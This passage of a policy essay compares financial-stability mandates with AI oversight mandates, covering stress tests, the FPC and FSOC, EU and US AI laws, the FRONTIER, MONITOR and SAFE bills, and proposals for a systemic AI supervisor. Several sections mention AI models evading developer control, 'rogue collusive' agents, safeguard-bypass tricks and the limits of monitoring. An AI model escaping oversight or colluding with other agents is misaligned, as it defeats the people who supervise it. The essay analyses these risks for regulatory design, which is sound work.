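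The advantage is that legislators would get a new number every quarter instead of waiting for a crisis. They could also check the forecasts afterwards, since growth should fall below the line in about one year out of twenty. But this check is weak, because even if the true chance of such a bad year were 10 percent, twice what the agency claimed, legislators would have a 39 percent chance of seeing at most one bad year in twenty. Growth also falls because of wars and pandemics, which the agency doesn't control.

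An agency could game the measure by choosing a short horizon. Tobias Adrian and other economists found in a 2022 article that easy financial conditions reduce the risk of a bad outcome over the next few quarters but increase it two or three years ahead. An agency judged on the one-year figure could therefore improve its score by letting a boom continue. Legislators would have to specify the longer horizon and preferably have someone outside the agency run the model.

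### Stress tests

In a stress test, officials invent a severe recession and estimate how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. Legislators can compare the scenario with past recessions, and they can see which banks are weak because officials publish each bank's results.

The agency still chooses how harsh the scenario is and how to describe the result. *No Stress III*, a critique of the Bank of England's 2016 test, objected that the Bank gave a reassuring message although one of the seven banks had failed and two more had problems. The Bank has since moved its main test from every year to every two years, which saves banks and officials a lot of work but halves how often Parliament gets a result.

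Tests of individual banks also miss what happens when many firms react to a shock at once, for instance by selling the same bonds. The Bank of England has therefore begun to test banks, insurers, funds and other firms together. It published its first results in November 2024 and plans to report on a second test, which covers private lending markets, in the first half of 2027.

American regulators disagree about how much of a stress test to reveal. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that the public had no chance to comment on the models and scenarios it used to set capital requirements. The following October, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its models and scenarios every year and invite comments before using new scenarios or making important changes to the models. Outsiders could then find mistakes and see whether the Fed had made the test easier.

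Banks would see the same information. If a model assumes that a certain kind of loan would lose 2 percent in a recession when the true figure is 6 percent, a bank that knows this can buy more of those loans and improve its test result while becoming riskier. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reported that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, compared such disclosure to handing out the test questions in advance. Barr also expected consultation to make the tests stagnate. When the Fed decided not to update banks' capital buffers from its 2026 test, he dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), arguing that this left the buffers at outdated levels.

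Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's capital falls by 3 points in one test and 5 in the next, the average is 4. Averaging makes the bank's capital requirement steadier but slower to respond when the bank becomes riskier.

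Congress could keep the models secret but give independent auditors access to them. The auditors would report on whether the test had become easier, without telling banks how each asset is treated. Legislators would have to trust the auditors, but they would no longer depend entirely on the agency's account of its own work.

### Guided discretion

Basel's rules include a simple public indicator of lending booms, the credit-to-GDP gap. It compares the ratio of private debt to GDP with that ratio's own long-run trend. National authorities can require banks to hold an extra layer of capital, the countercyclical buffer, when credit is growing too fast, and release it in a downturn. For gaps between 2 and 10 points, the Basel guide gives

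buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is zero below that range and 2.5 percent above it, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25 percent.

The authorities need not follow the formula. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar index for AI and describes the arrangement as "guided discretion", in which officials must respond publicly to the indicator but make the final decision. A legislator can check whether they departed from the formula and what reason they gave.

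Regulators commonly depart from the buffer that the credit gap implies, often sensibly. Britain's gap has been negative for years, which implies a buffer of zero, yet the FPC has kept the buffer at 2 percent since July 2023. Part of the problem is that a long boom pulls up the trend against which the gap is measured. If debt rises from 100 to 130 percent of GDP, the trend may reach 120. If debt then falls to 110, the gap will be −10 and may stay negative well into the next boom.

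Officials who want to avoid an unpopular decision can use the same flaw as an excuse. Bailey wrote that the committee considers its published indicators alongside other information, including what supervisors learn from firms. Outsiders can require an explanation from officials, but they often can't tell whether it is right because they can't see the other information.

### The British committee and the American council

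The FPC and its American counterpart, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), both watch for risks to the whole financial system, but their mandates differ a good deal. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, as Parliament amended it in 2012, the FPC must first contribute to financial stability, mainly by identifying and reducing systemic risks. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment. The first objective does not require or authorise any action that, in the committee's opinion, would significantly harm the financial sector's ability to contribute to growth in the medium or long term.

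The finance ministry must send the committee recommendations every year. For each one, the committee must say in writing what it has done or will do, or why it does not intend to act, and the ministry must publish the exchange. In November 2025, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) asked the committee to support home ownership, sustainable finance and the competitiveness of British finance, among other things, and to be open about any conflict between its objectives.

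In its reply, the committee cited the lower capital benchmark and a change to its mortgage rule. The rule aims to limit loans that are large relative to the borrower's income to 15 percent of new mortgages. The limit had applied to each lender, but the committee had recommended letting individual lenders exceed it as long as the share across all lenders stayed within 15 percent. By December, nine lenders with about 40 percent of the market had permission to exceed it.

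The British ranking is weaker than it looks, because the Act never defines how much stability is enough. The committee itself decides when the first objective is secure enough to turn to the second, and whether its actions would harm growth too much. It mostly describes stability and growth as complementary, so it rarely has to admit a trade-off. But growth is a separate and lower objective in British law, and the letters are public, so a member of Parliament can point to a particular decision, such as the mortgage change, and ask what it did to resilience.

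FSOC is a council of regulators chaired by the treasury secretary. Congress gave it three broad purposes in 2010: to identify risks to financial stability, promote market discipline and respond to emerging threats. Its strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, for supervision by the Fed. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that must include the treasury secretary's, so FSOC is not an independent agency in Tucker's sense. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. A court overturned the designation of the insurer MetLife, and the council had released the other three companies by 2018.

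Congress has not defined a "threat" to financial stability. FSOC does so in guidance, which it has rewritten twice and may soon rewrite again.

| Guidance | What counts as a threat | Where the council starts | Must weigh costs and the likelihood of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An impairment that would severely damage the economy | Risky activities, with single firms as a fallback | Yes |
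| 2023 | Anything that could "substantially impair" the system's support for the economy | Activities or firms | No |
| 2026 proposal | As in 2019 | As in 2019 | Yes |

The 2019 version came under President Trump, the 2023 version under President Biden and the latest proposal under Trump again. A company could qualify for Fed supervision under one version but not the next, although the statute did not change.

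The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2026) also proposes to start considering "impediments to economic growth and economic security" when it looks for risks to stability. It reasons that growth is the strongest foundation for stability, so a regulation that holds back growth may itself be a risk. This is partly right, because borrowers default more often in a stagnant economy, and a financial system that hardly lends would be of little use however safe it was.

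But if growth is part of stability, no outcome clearly counts as failure. The council could present a stricter capital rule as protection against crises and a looser one as protection against slow growth. It fairly criticizes the term "destabilizing activities" as unclear and circular, and proposes to drop it from its list of vulnerabilities. Yet its own definition of economic security, the nation's ability to "preserve fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets", covers most of economic policy.

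The change began before the proposal. At a meeting in December 2025, Christina Skinner described plans for a "pro-growth agenda" and for making economic security part of stability policy, according to minutes from the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, 2025). Skinner, a legal scholar who had warned in 2021 that the Fed might expand beyond its mandates, was by then the Treasury official in charge of the council's staff. Her warning and her plans are compatible, because voters can remove the administration that runs FSOC but not the governors of the Fed. But the commitment problem remains, because FSOC is supposed to guard against the risks of booms, and the treasury secretary who chairs it may want a boom before the next election.

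The council was still working on the final guidance at its July 2026 meeting, where it also discussed an exercise on geopolitical risk, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In September it heard about household finances and fraud, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

Changing guidance has already made financial stability oversight hard to audit. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) set out to assess whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, but declined to reach a conclusion because FSOC was about to replace it. The inspectors also found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained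 that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees were watching for risks. Perhaps no company needed designating, but as with a quiet decade, an outsider can't tell whether the inactivity was justified or negligent.

### The gap before 2008

Britain's experience before 2008 is the best argument against narrow mandates. In 1997 the government decided to move bank supervision from the Bank of England to a new body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Under a memorandum, the FSA supervised individual firms, the Bank looked after the stability of the system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for the law and the overall structure of regulation.

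The Bank of England did well at its clearest job, controlling inflation. In the ten years to mid-2007, inflation strayed more than a percentage point from target only once. During the same years, the mortgage lender Northern Rock grew quickly by borrowing in financial markets instead of relying on savers' deposits. Those markets froze in August 2007, and in September Northern Rock's customers queued to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank since 1866.

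The Bank had written publicly about lenders' growing dependence on market funding, but it had no power to make them change. The FSA had that power, but it looked at lenders one by one, and each seemed sound as long as the markets stayed open. In 2010 the Treasury concluded that no single institution had had the responsibility, authority and powers to watch the whole system and act.

The United States had a similar gap. The insurer AIG had sold banks around the world protection against losses on mortgage-related investments. Its regulators concentrated on its insurance companies and small savings bank, and none dealt effectively with the danger to everyone who relied on that protection. In September 2008 the Fed had to rescue AIG with an initial loan of $85 billion.

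Defenders of wide mandates conclude that risk builds up in areas that agencies can truthfully say are not their job. Legislators can't predict the next crisis, so they should use broad language and let officials follow risks wherever they arise. That is a good reason for FSOC's broad purposes, which include identifying risks from outside finance.

The reply is that no body in Britain was clearly responsible for system-wide risk, and that a wider mandate would not have fixed this. The memorandum had already given the Bank broad responsibility for the stability of the whole system. But the Bank had no statutory stability objective until 2009 and few tools apart from lending. It also had a precise inflation target to meet, and the multitask model predicts that its work on stability would suffer as a result. Giving all three bodies a vague duty to protect stability would have made it even easier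 for each to wait for the others.

In the 2012 Act, Parliament abolished the FSA and created the FPC, making it clearly responsible for financial stability. The FPC has a fairly narrow purpose but can look for risks almost anywhere. The Act covers risks to British stability that arise abroad, and the committee can recommend that the Treasury bring new activities under regulation. Its letter of December 2025 gives recent examples of regulation being extended, to technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend and to stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. A legislature can therefore let an agency search widely for threats without giving it many goals or the power to act on everything it finds.

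But ownership did not prevent the next failure. In September 2022 British government bond prices fell sharply. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to invest in these bonds and had to sell them quickly to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. The FPC had examined the risk from this borrowing in 2018, but it could not give orders to pension funds, which have a separate regulator.

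In March 2023 it recommended that the pensions regulator ensure these funds can withstand a rise in bond yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Outsiders can compare that number with past jumps in yields and ask the regulator how many funds meet it.

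## The mandates AI oversight bodies have and are being offered

The 2.5-point rule for British pension funds specifies what a fund must withstand. AI laws also contain numbers, but most specify how large a possible disaster must be before the law applies. Legislators have otherwise defined AI mandates by listing dangers, and some lists are much longer than others.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the companies and people who use them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

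Almost any serious social harm fits this wording. Examples in the Act's preamble include damage to democratic processes, discriminatory content, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across an entire city. The Act ties the risk to a model's capabilities, so "systemic" does not have its financial meaning here. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and each company assesses its own models.

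The Code of Practice of July 2025 is much more specific. Independent experts wrote it to help companies show that they comply with the Act, and signing is voluntary. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing the ability to direct, correct or shut down a model
- large cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

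These four risks are a minimum. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and an appendix lists areas to consider, from public mental health to concentration of power. But a company has to fully assess discrimination, for example, only if it first decides that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. Companies therefore decide first how far the Act's vague definition of systemic risk reaches, and officials can challenge their decisions.

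The officials work in the European Commission's AI Office. The Act lets the Commission demand information, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. The Commission is independent of national governments, but it also proposes laws and promotes European industry, so it is not a specialised agency of the kind Tucker has in mind. It can change the computing threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object, but changing the definition of systemic risk would take a new law.

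### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute without a statute in November 2023, inside the government's science and technology department. The institute tests advanced models and does research, but the government gave it no power to stop a release. Its first programme covered dangerous misuse, loss of control and effects on society.

In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and continued its research on loss of control.

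The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changed more. In early 2025 NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the work it expected of outside research partners, and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. His announcement left out the old institute's work on authenticating AI-generated content.

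CAISI was also given the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and defending American companies against foreign regulation that Lutnick considered unnecessary. It now had fewer harms to address and a new commercial aim. In both countries a minister changed the institute's scope without a vote in the legislature, and a later minister could reverse the change in the same way.

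### Federal control of releases

While CAISI's list of harms shrank, the White House and the Commerce Department took more control over which models companies could release. A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which, according to S&P Global, developers may give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

On 12 June the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress from both parties asked which legal authority the department had used and how it had evaluated the models (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear process set out in law.

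The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the result as a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Five Democratic senators complained in August about opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Another letter asked how officials decide that a model is risky enough to restrict (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). If the critics are right, this is mission creep through an existing power, as with long-lasting QE.

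### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for most later American definitions. A "catastrophic risk" has to pass two tests. The first is size: the model must be capable of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second is the route. The model must do one of three things:

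- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

If a medical chatbot gave the same bad advice in 20 hospitals and five patients died in each, the risk would fall outside the definition, because the 100 deaths would come from 20 separate incidents and none would occur through a listed route. The definition would cover a model that might help a terrorist make a biological weapon capable of killing 60 people.

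California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The law gives the state no power to block a model, but the attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor, can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates each year to which models and developers the law covers, but only the legislature can adopt them.

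The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered disasters causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law. They extended it to smaller disasters by lowering the threshold to California's level, but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models.

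New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial services department can write detailed rules. The office answers to the governor's appointee, but unlike California's officials, it can add to companies' reporting duties without new legislation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposals began with a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published in June 2026. It would have made the leading state requirements national, according to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and given CAISI a basis in law, with a director chosen by the commerce secretary. It would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls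 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal proposal so far but thought the ban on state regulation would make it harmful overall.

In July the same two sponsors introduced a more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It copied California's size thresholds almost word for word but slightly widened the routes to include help with a cyber weapon. It would apply to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million. The largest, with $10 billion in spending and over $5 billion in revenue, would also need an assessment from a government-licensed private verification organisation.

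These organisations would have to judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defined this as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluators would therefore have to weigh safety against benefits rather than put safety first.

This standard would be hard to check. Suppose a model is expected to produce $1 billion in benefits but might help cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. American transport regulators value a life at roughly $13 million in cost-benefit analyses. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 10 lives, or $130 million, and the model passes. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $1.3 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so two honest evaluators could reach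 opposite verdicts.

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the evaluators, receive incident reports and write the rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The official could raise the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans over time. But the July text let the official only raise, not lower, the computing power, spending and revenue thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. If better methods later let a developer train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the developer could drop below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the law.

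The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who would therefore have little protection from political pressure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill provides for the office and notes that the secretary could order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one it used only internally. Moving these powers to an independent commission would not help much, since after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could dismiss its members too.

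The July bill would also have displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to another LessWrong commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of a revised version in November. Obernolte has not formally joined that version.

### Three bills in December 2026

Two more bills have joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and released a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy is a Republican, so SAFE is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

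Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a big change from the summer's proposals.

| Bill | Who evaluates models | What developers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
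| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before each release |
| SAFE | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's present control over releases into law. That would address the complaint about missing authority, but it would also give a commerce secretary more formal power to favour or punish a company. The new regulator would be part of a department whose main job is to promote American business.

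SAFE would let officials impose the most far-reaching requirements. CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the resources used to build new models, or maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people directing the work. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

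The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the aim as protecting public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Jacobs said the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Much of that adaptation would come from CAISI revising its standards, so SAFE would let officials extend its reach more than the July version of FRONTIER would. The draft explicitly states the power to slow the industry, as the major questions doctrine would require. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

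### Narrower and wider alternatives

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a narrower draft that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The size thresholds match California's, but the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the companies may pay, would report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

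If evaluators found that a model could help build a biological weapon but saw no sign that anyone was about to try, the company could cite the word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill to argue that the government had to wait. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflects policies the company has advocated openly since June.

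Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much wider mandate in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which covers threats to civil liberties, economic competitiveness and "healthy labor and other markets" as well as to public safety. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department before releasing their most advanced systems. The programme would give Congress evidence for deciding what further regulation to write, so the list of risks would mainly guide what officials study.

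Homeland Security would have the central role in two other proposals. A bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the department order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A proposal from Sen. Blackburn's office would have developers report regularly to the department and the White House science office recommend updates to the rules every year. If Congress passed several of these bills, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security would each oversee part of AI, much as three British bodies divided financial oversight before 2008.

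### Risks between many systems

Recent incidents involving several AI systems at once have helped to create demand for new laws. In September, Schiff (2026) warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Three days later, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited the summer's "multi-agent AI incidents" as a reason to act. Yet the letter's main requests were for binding standards, independent evaluations and protection for state laws, all of which could leave regulators examining one developer at a time.

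How much the definitions cover depends on the case. Three invented ones show where the July text of FRONTIER draws the line:

| What happens | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Agents from three companies together carry out one cyberattack that causes $1.5 billion in damage | Yes, for each model that contributed materially |
| Agents steal $50 million in each of 30 unrelated thefts, using the same weakness | Probably not, because no single incident reaches $1 billion |
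| Thousands of trading agents sell the same shares at once and the market loses $500 billion | No, because lawful selling is not a listed route and lost share value does not count as property damage |

The bill might still exclude the first case, because it does not cover harm from a combination of software when the developer's own model did not contribute materially. If a hundred agents each did one percent of the damage, each developer could argue that its model did not. The second case depends on what counts as one incident, which the July text does not define. In the third, every agent might work as its developer intended, so inspecting them one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

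The same bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, whereas California requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. With reports from every large developer, the under secretary could notice several models failing in the same way, but could still use the powers to respond only on particular companies.

SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities come closer to a macroprudential tool. The danger they address comes partly from competition, since a developer that slows down alone may lose ground to the others. CAISI could remove that risk by setting similar limits for all developers. Such limits could not prevent the trading crash, because agents with modest capabilities can all sell at the same moment.

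Some existing bodies already study interactions between AI systems. The EU's Code of Practice lists a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems among the sources of risk that companies must consider, but it does not require two companies to test their models together. In 2024 Britain's institute started a grants programme for "systemic AI safety", which pays for research on protecting the infrastructure and institutions that come to depend on AI. In 2026 CAISI began work on voluntary standards for how AI agents identify themselves and work with one another.

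## How wide an AI systemic supervisor's mandate should be

Regulators who examine one developer or one model at a time would miss failures like the trading crash described above. Several researchers have therefore proposed supervising AI roughly as financial authorities have supervised banks since 2008, by looking for risks that build up across the system. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as placing an order or changing a record, as well as producing text or predictions.

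### Why agents can fail together

Suppose 100 companies each run an agent with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If instead all 100 agents run on the same model and the failures come from a flaw in that model, the average is still one failure a year, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail at once.

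Adding more agents hardly helps. If any two agents' results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average result across K agents is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

where σ² is the variance of one agent's result. With ρ = 0.2, the part in brackets falls from 0.28 for 10 agents to 0.208 for 100, and it never goes below 0.2. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar limit for the average loss in the worst cases. Both are Federal Reserve economists, writing in their own names.

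Failures can also spread from one agent to another. If each failing agent brings down 0.5 others on average, one initial failure leads to two in total, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. Above 1, a failure can spread through much of the network. Cutting technical connections lowers this number, but a compromised agent may still mislead others through messages in ordinary language. Using different models doesn't completely solve the problem either, because Nagaraj and Lee show that agents which defer to one another more under stress can start to move together even without a shared model.

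*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) predicts similar problems outside finance, for example if rival platforms' moderation systems all adopt the same wrong view of which speech to allow. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the danger depends less on how capable the models are than on how institutions distribute, connect and govern them. A law that applies only above a certain amount of computing power could therefore miss a large population of modest agents.

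### A warning system modelled on bank rules

Mehta offers the most detailed plan for such a supervisor. It covers the models that AI companies use internally, because these are often the most capable and few rules apply to them. The plan would start as a voluntary pilot and could later become law.

One half of the plan is a channel for company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators to report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each one to a group of specialists with a response plan ready. It would also look for patterns that no single company can see. For example, if the same trick for getting around safeguards worked on two companies' models within a short period, the coordinator would treat that as a warning about the whole industry.

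The other half consists of three measures that determine how many precautions a model needs. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 scores 40. If its developer isolates it, cutting its reach to 0.01, the score falls to 0.8. Mehta would set a minimum value for reach, since a company can quickly connect an isolated model to other systems.

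The second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Suppose a company's own staff test a model for 2,000 hours with full access, and the coordinator gives them an independence weight of 0.3, so their work counts as 600 hours. If fully independent outsiders spend the same time but can only send the model questions, they get an access weight of 0.2 and their work counts as 400 hours. With full access, it would count as 2,000. The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Poor scores would trigger more isolation, slower deployment or extra audits.

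The first measure could hide the build-up it is meant to reveal, because Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If every company doubles its models' autonomy, the autonomy scores do not change. Legislators who wanted to compare one year with another would also need a fixed scale.

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail. Companies might capture the regulator, game the measures, or race to finish a model before stricter rules apply. Compliance costs might favour large companies, strict rules might push research underground, and developers might move to lenient countries. The coordinator might also abuse its position, for instance by using safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies out of favour. He proposes to guard against such abuse with legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board, court review,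 and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

His remedy for gaming comes from banking. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own risk model cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives £100 billion and the bank's model gives £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. An AI company would publish both its own score and one from a standard table, so outsiders could see the gap.

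*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) offers a measure aimed more directly at shared failure in finance. Its AI Monoculture Index multiplies three estimates, including one of how similar firms' models are. The paper also proposes a stress test in which many firms' models receive the same extreme signal, with capital surcharges for firms whose models are too alike.

### Why monitoring may not be enough

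A reporting channel helps only if somebody can act on the report in time. Nagaraj and Lee argue that for irreversible harm this may be impossible. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that an agent completes a disastrous action before anyone can respond. The chance of at least one such disaster in ten years is about 26 percent, however good the monitoring is. If engineers remove half of the ways agents could take that action, and the yearly chance falls to 1.5 percent, the ten-year chance falls to 14 percent.

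Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion follows partly from their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which means monitoring cannot stop it in their model. They use illustrative numbers and do not estimate how much real AI risk is of this kind. A bank can often reverse a mistaken payment, but nobody can withdraw the design of a pathogen once it is public. Monitoring may also help indirectly, by revealing which actions engineers should block. Still, the argument shows why a supervisor that can only collect reports would be too weak for some risks.

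It also shows why bank-style capital does not transfer well. Capital works because it is in the same unit as the loss, and later income can make up for a financial loss. Nagaraj and Lee replace it with containment, meaning limits on what an agent can reach or do. They would also limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. Companies left to themselves will do too little of this because others bear part of the damage when a failure spreads.

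Mehta's plan already includes some prevention, such as isolating models and restricting their tools. But telling companies in advance which models they may rely on is much more intrusive than reading their reports. Tucker's work on central banks suggests that the stronger a power is, the more precisely a legislature should define the purpose for which officials may use it.

### The case for a narrow mandate

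Some people who want a good deal of AI regulation support a narrow first law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) drew on contributors from industry, academia and civil society. It advised that if the British government began with a narrow bill, the bill should focus on public-safety risks from the most capable systems. Regulators of health, finance and other sectors would remain responsible for AI in their own fields and would get more money and expertise. Ministers and technical bodies would settle details such as thresholds, which change too quickly to fix in an act of Parliament.

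*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also proposes a flexible regulator for only the most advanced AI, and would deal with discrimination by updating the relevant law. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie wants mandatory tests before release to supplement sector regulation. He thinks sector regulation works well for some issues but is already under strain.

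The strongest argument for this approach is that no existing regulator is naturally responsible for shared failure, while most other harms from AI have one that is. A hospital regulator already knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like. MacCarthy (2023) notes in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* that New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. If the new supervisor also took on hiring and diagnosis, it would duplicate this work and have less attention for the one problem that nobody else covers. The multitask model predicts that it would neglect the job that is hardest to measure, which here is preventing rare disasters.

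A broad mandate may also attract political control. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) bases this argument on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely regulate themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. That system had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules. Frazier expects an AI body that writes standards, investigates companies and blocks releases to come under similar government control. He proposes several specialised private evaluators, each under an existing agency, with common thresholds and minimum standards left to CAISI, the federal AI testing centre.

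Frazier's plan suits risks that fall within one field, such as AI help with building biological weapons. It is less suited to failures that cascade across fields, such as one that begins with a software company's AI agents and ends in a hospital. Dividing supervision by field could recreate the gap that a systemic supervisor is supposed to close.

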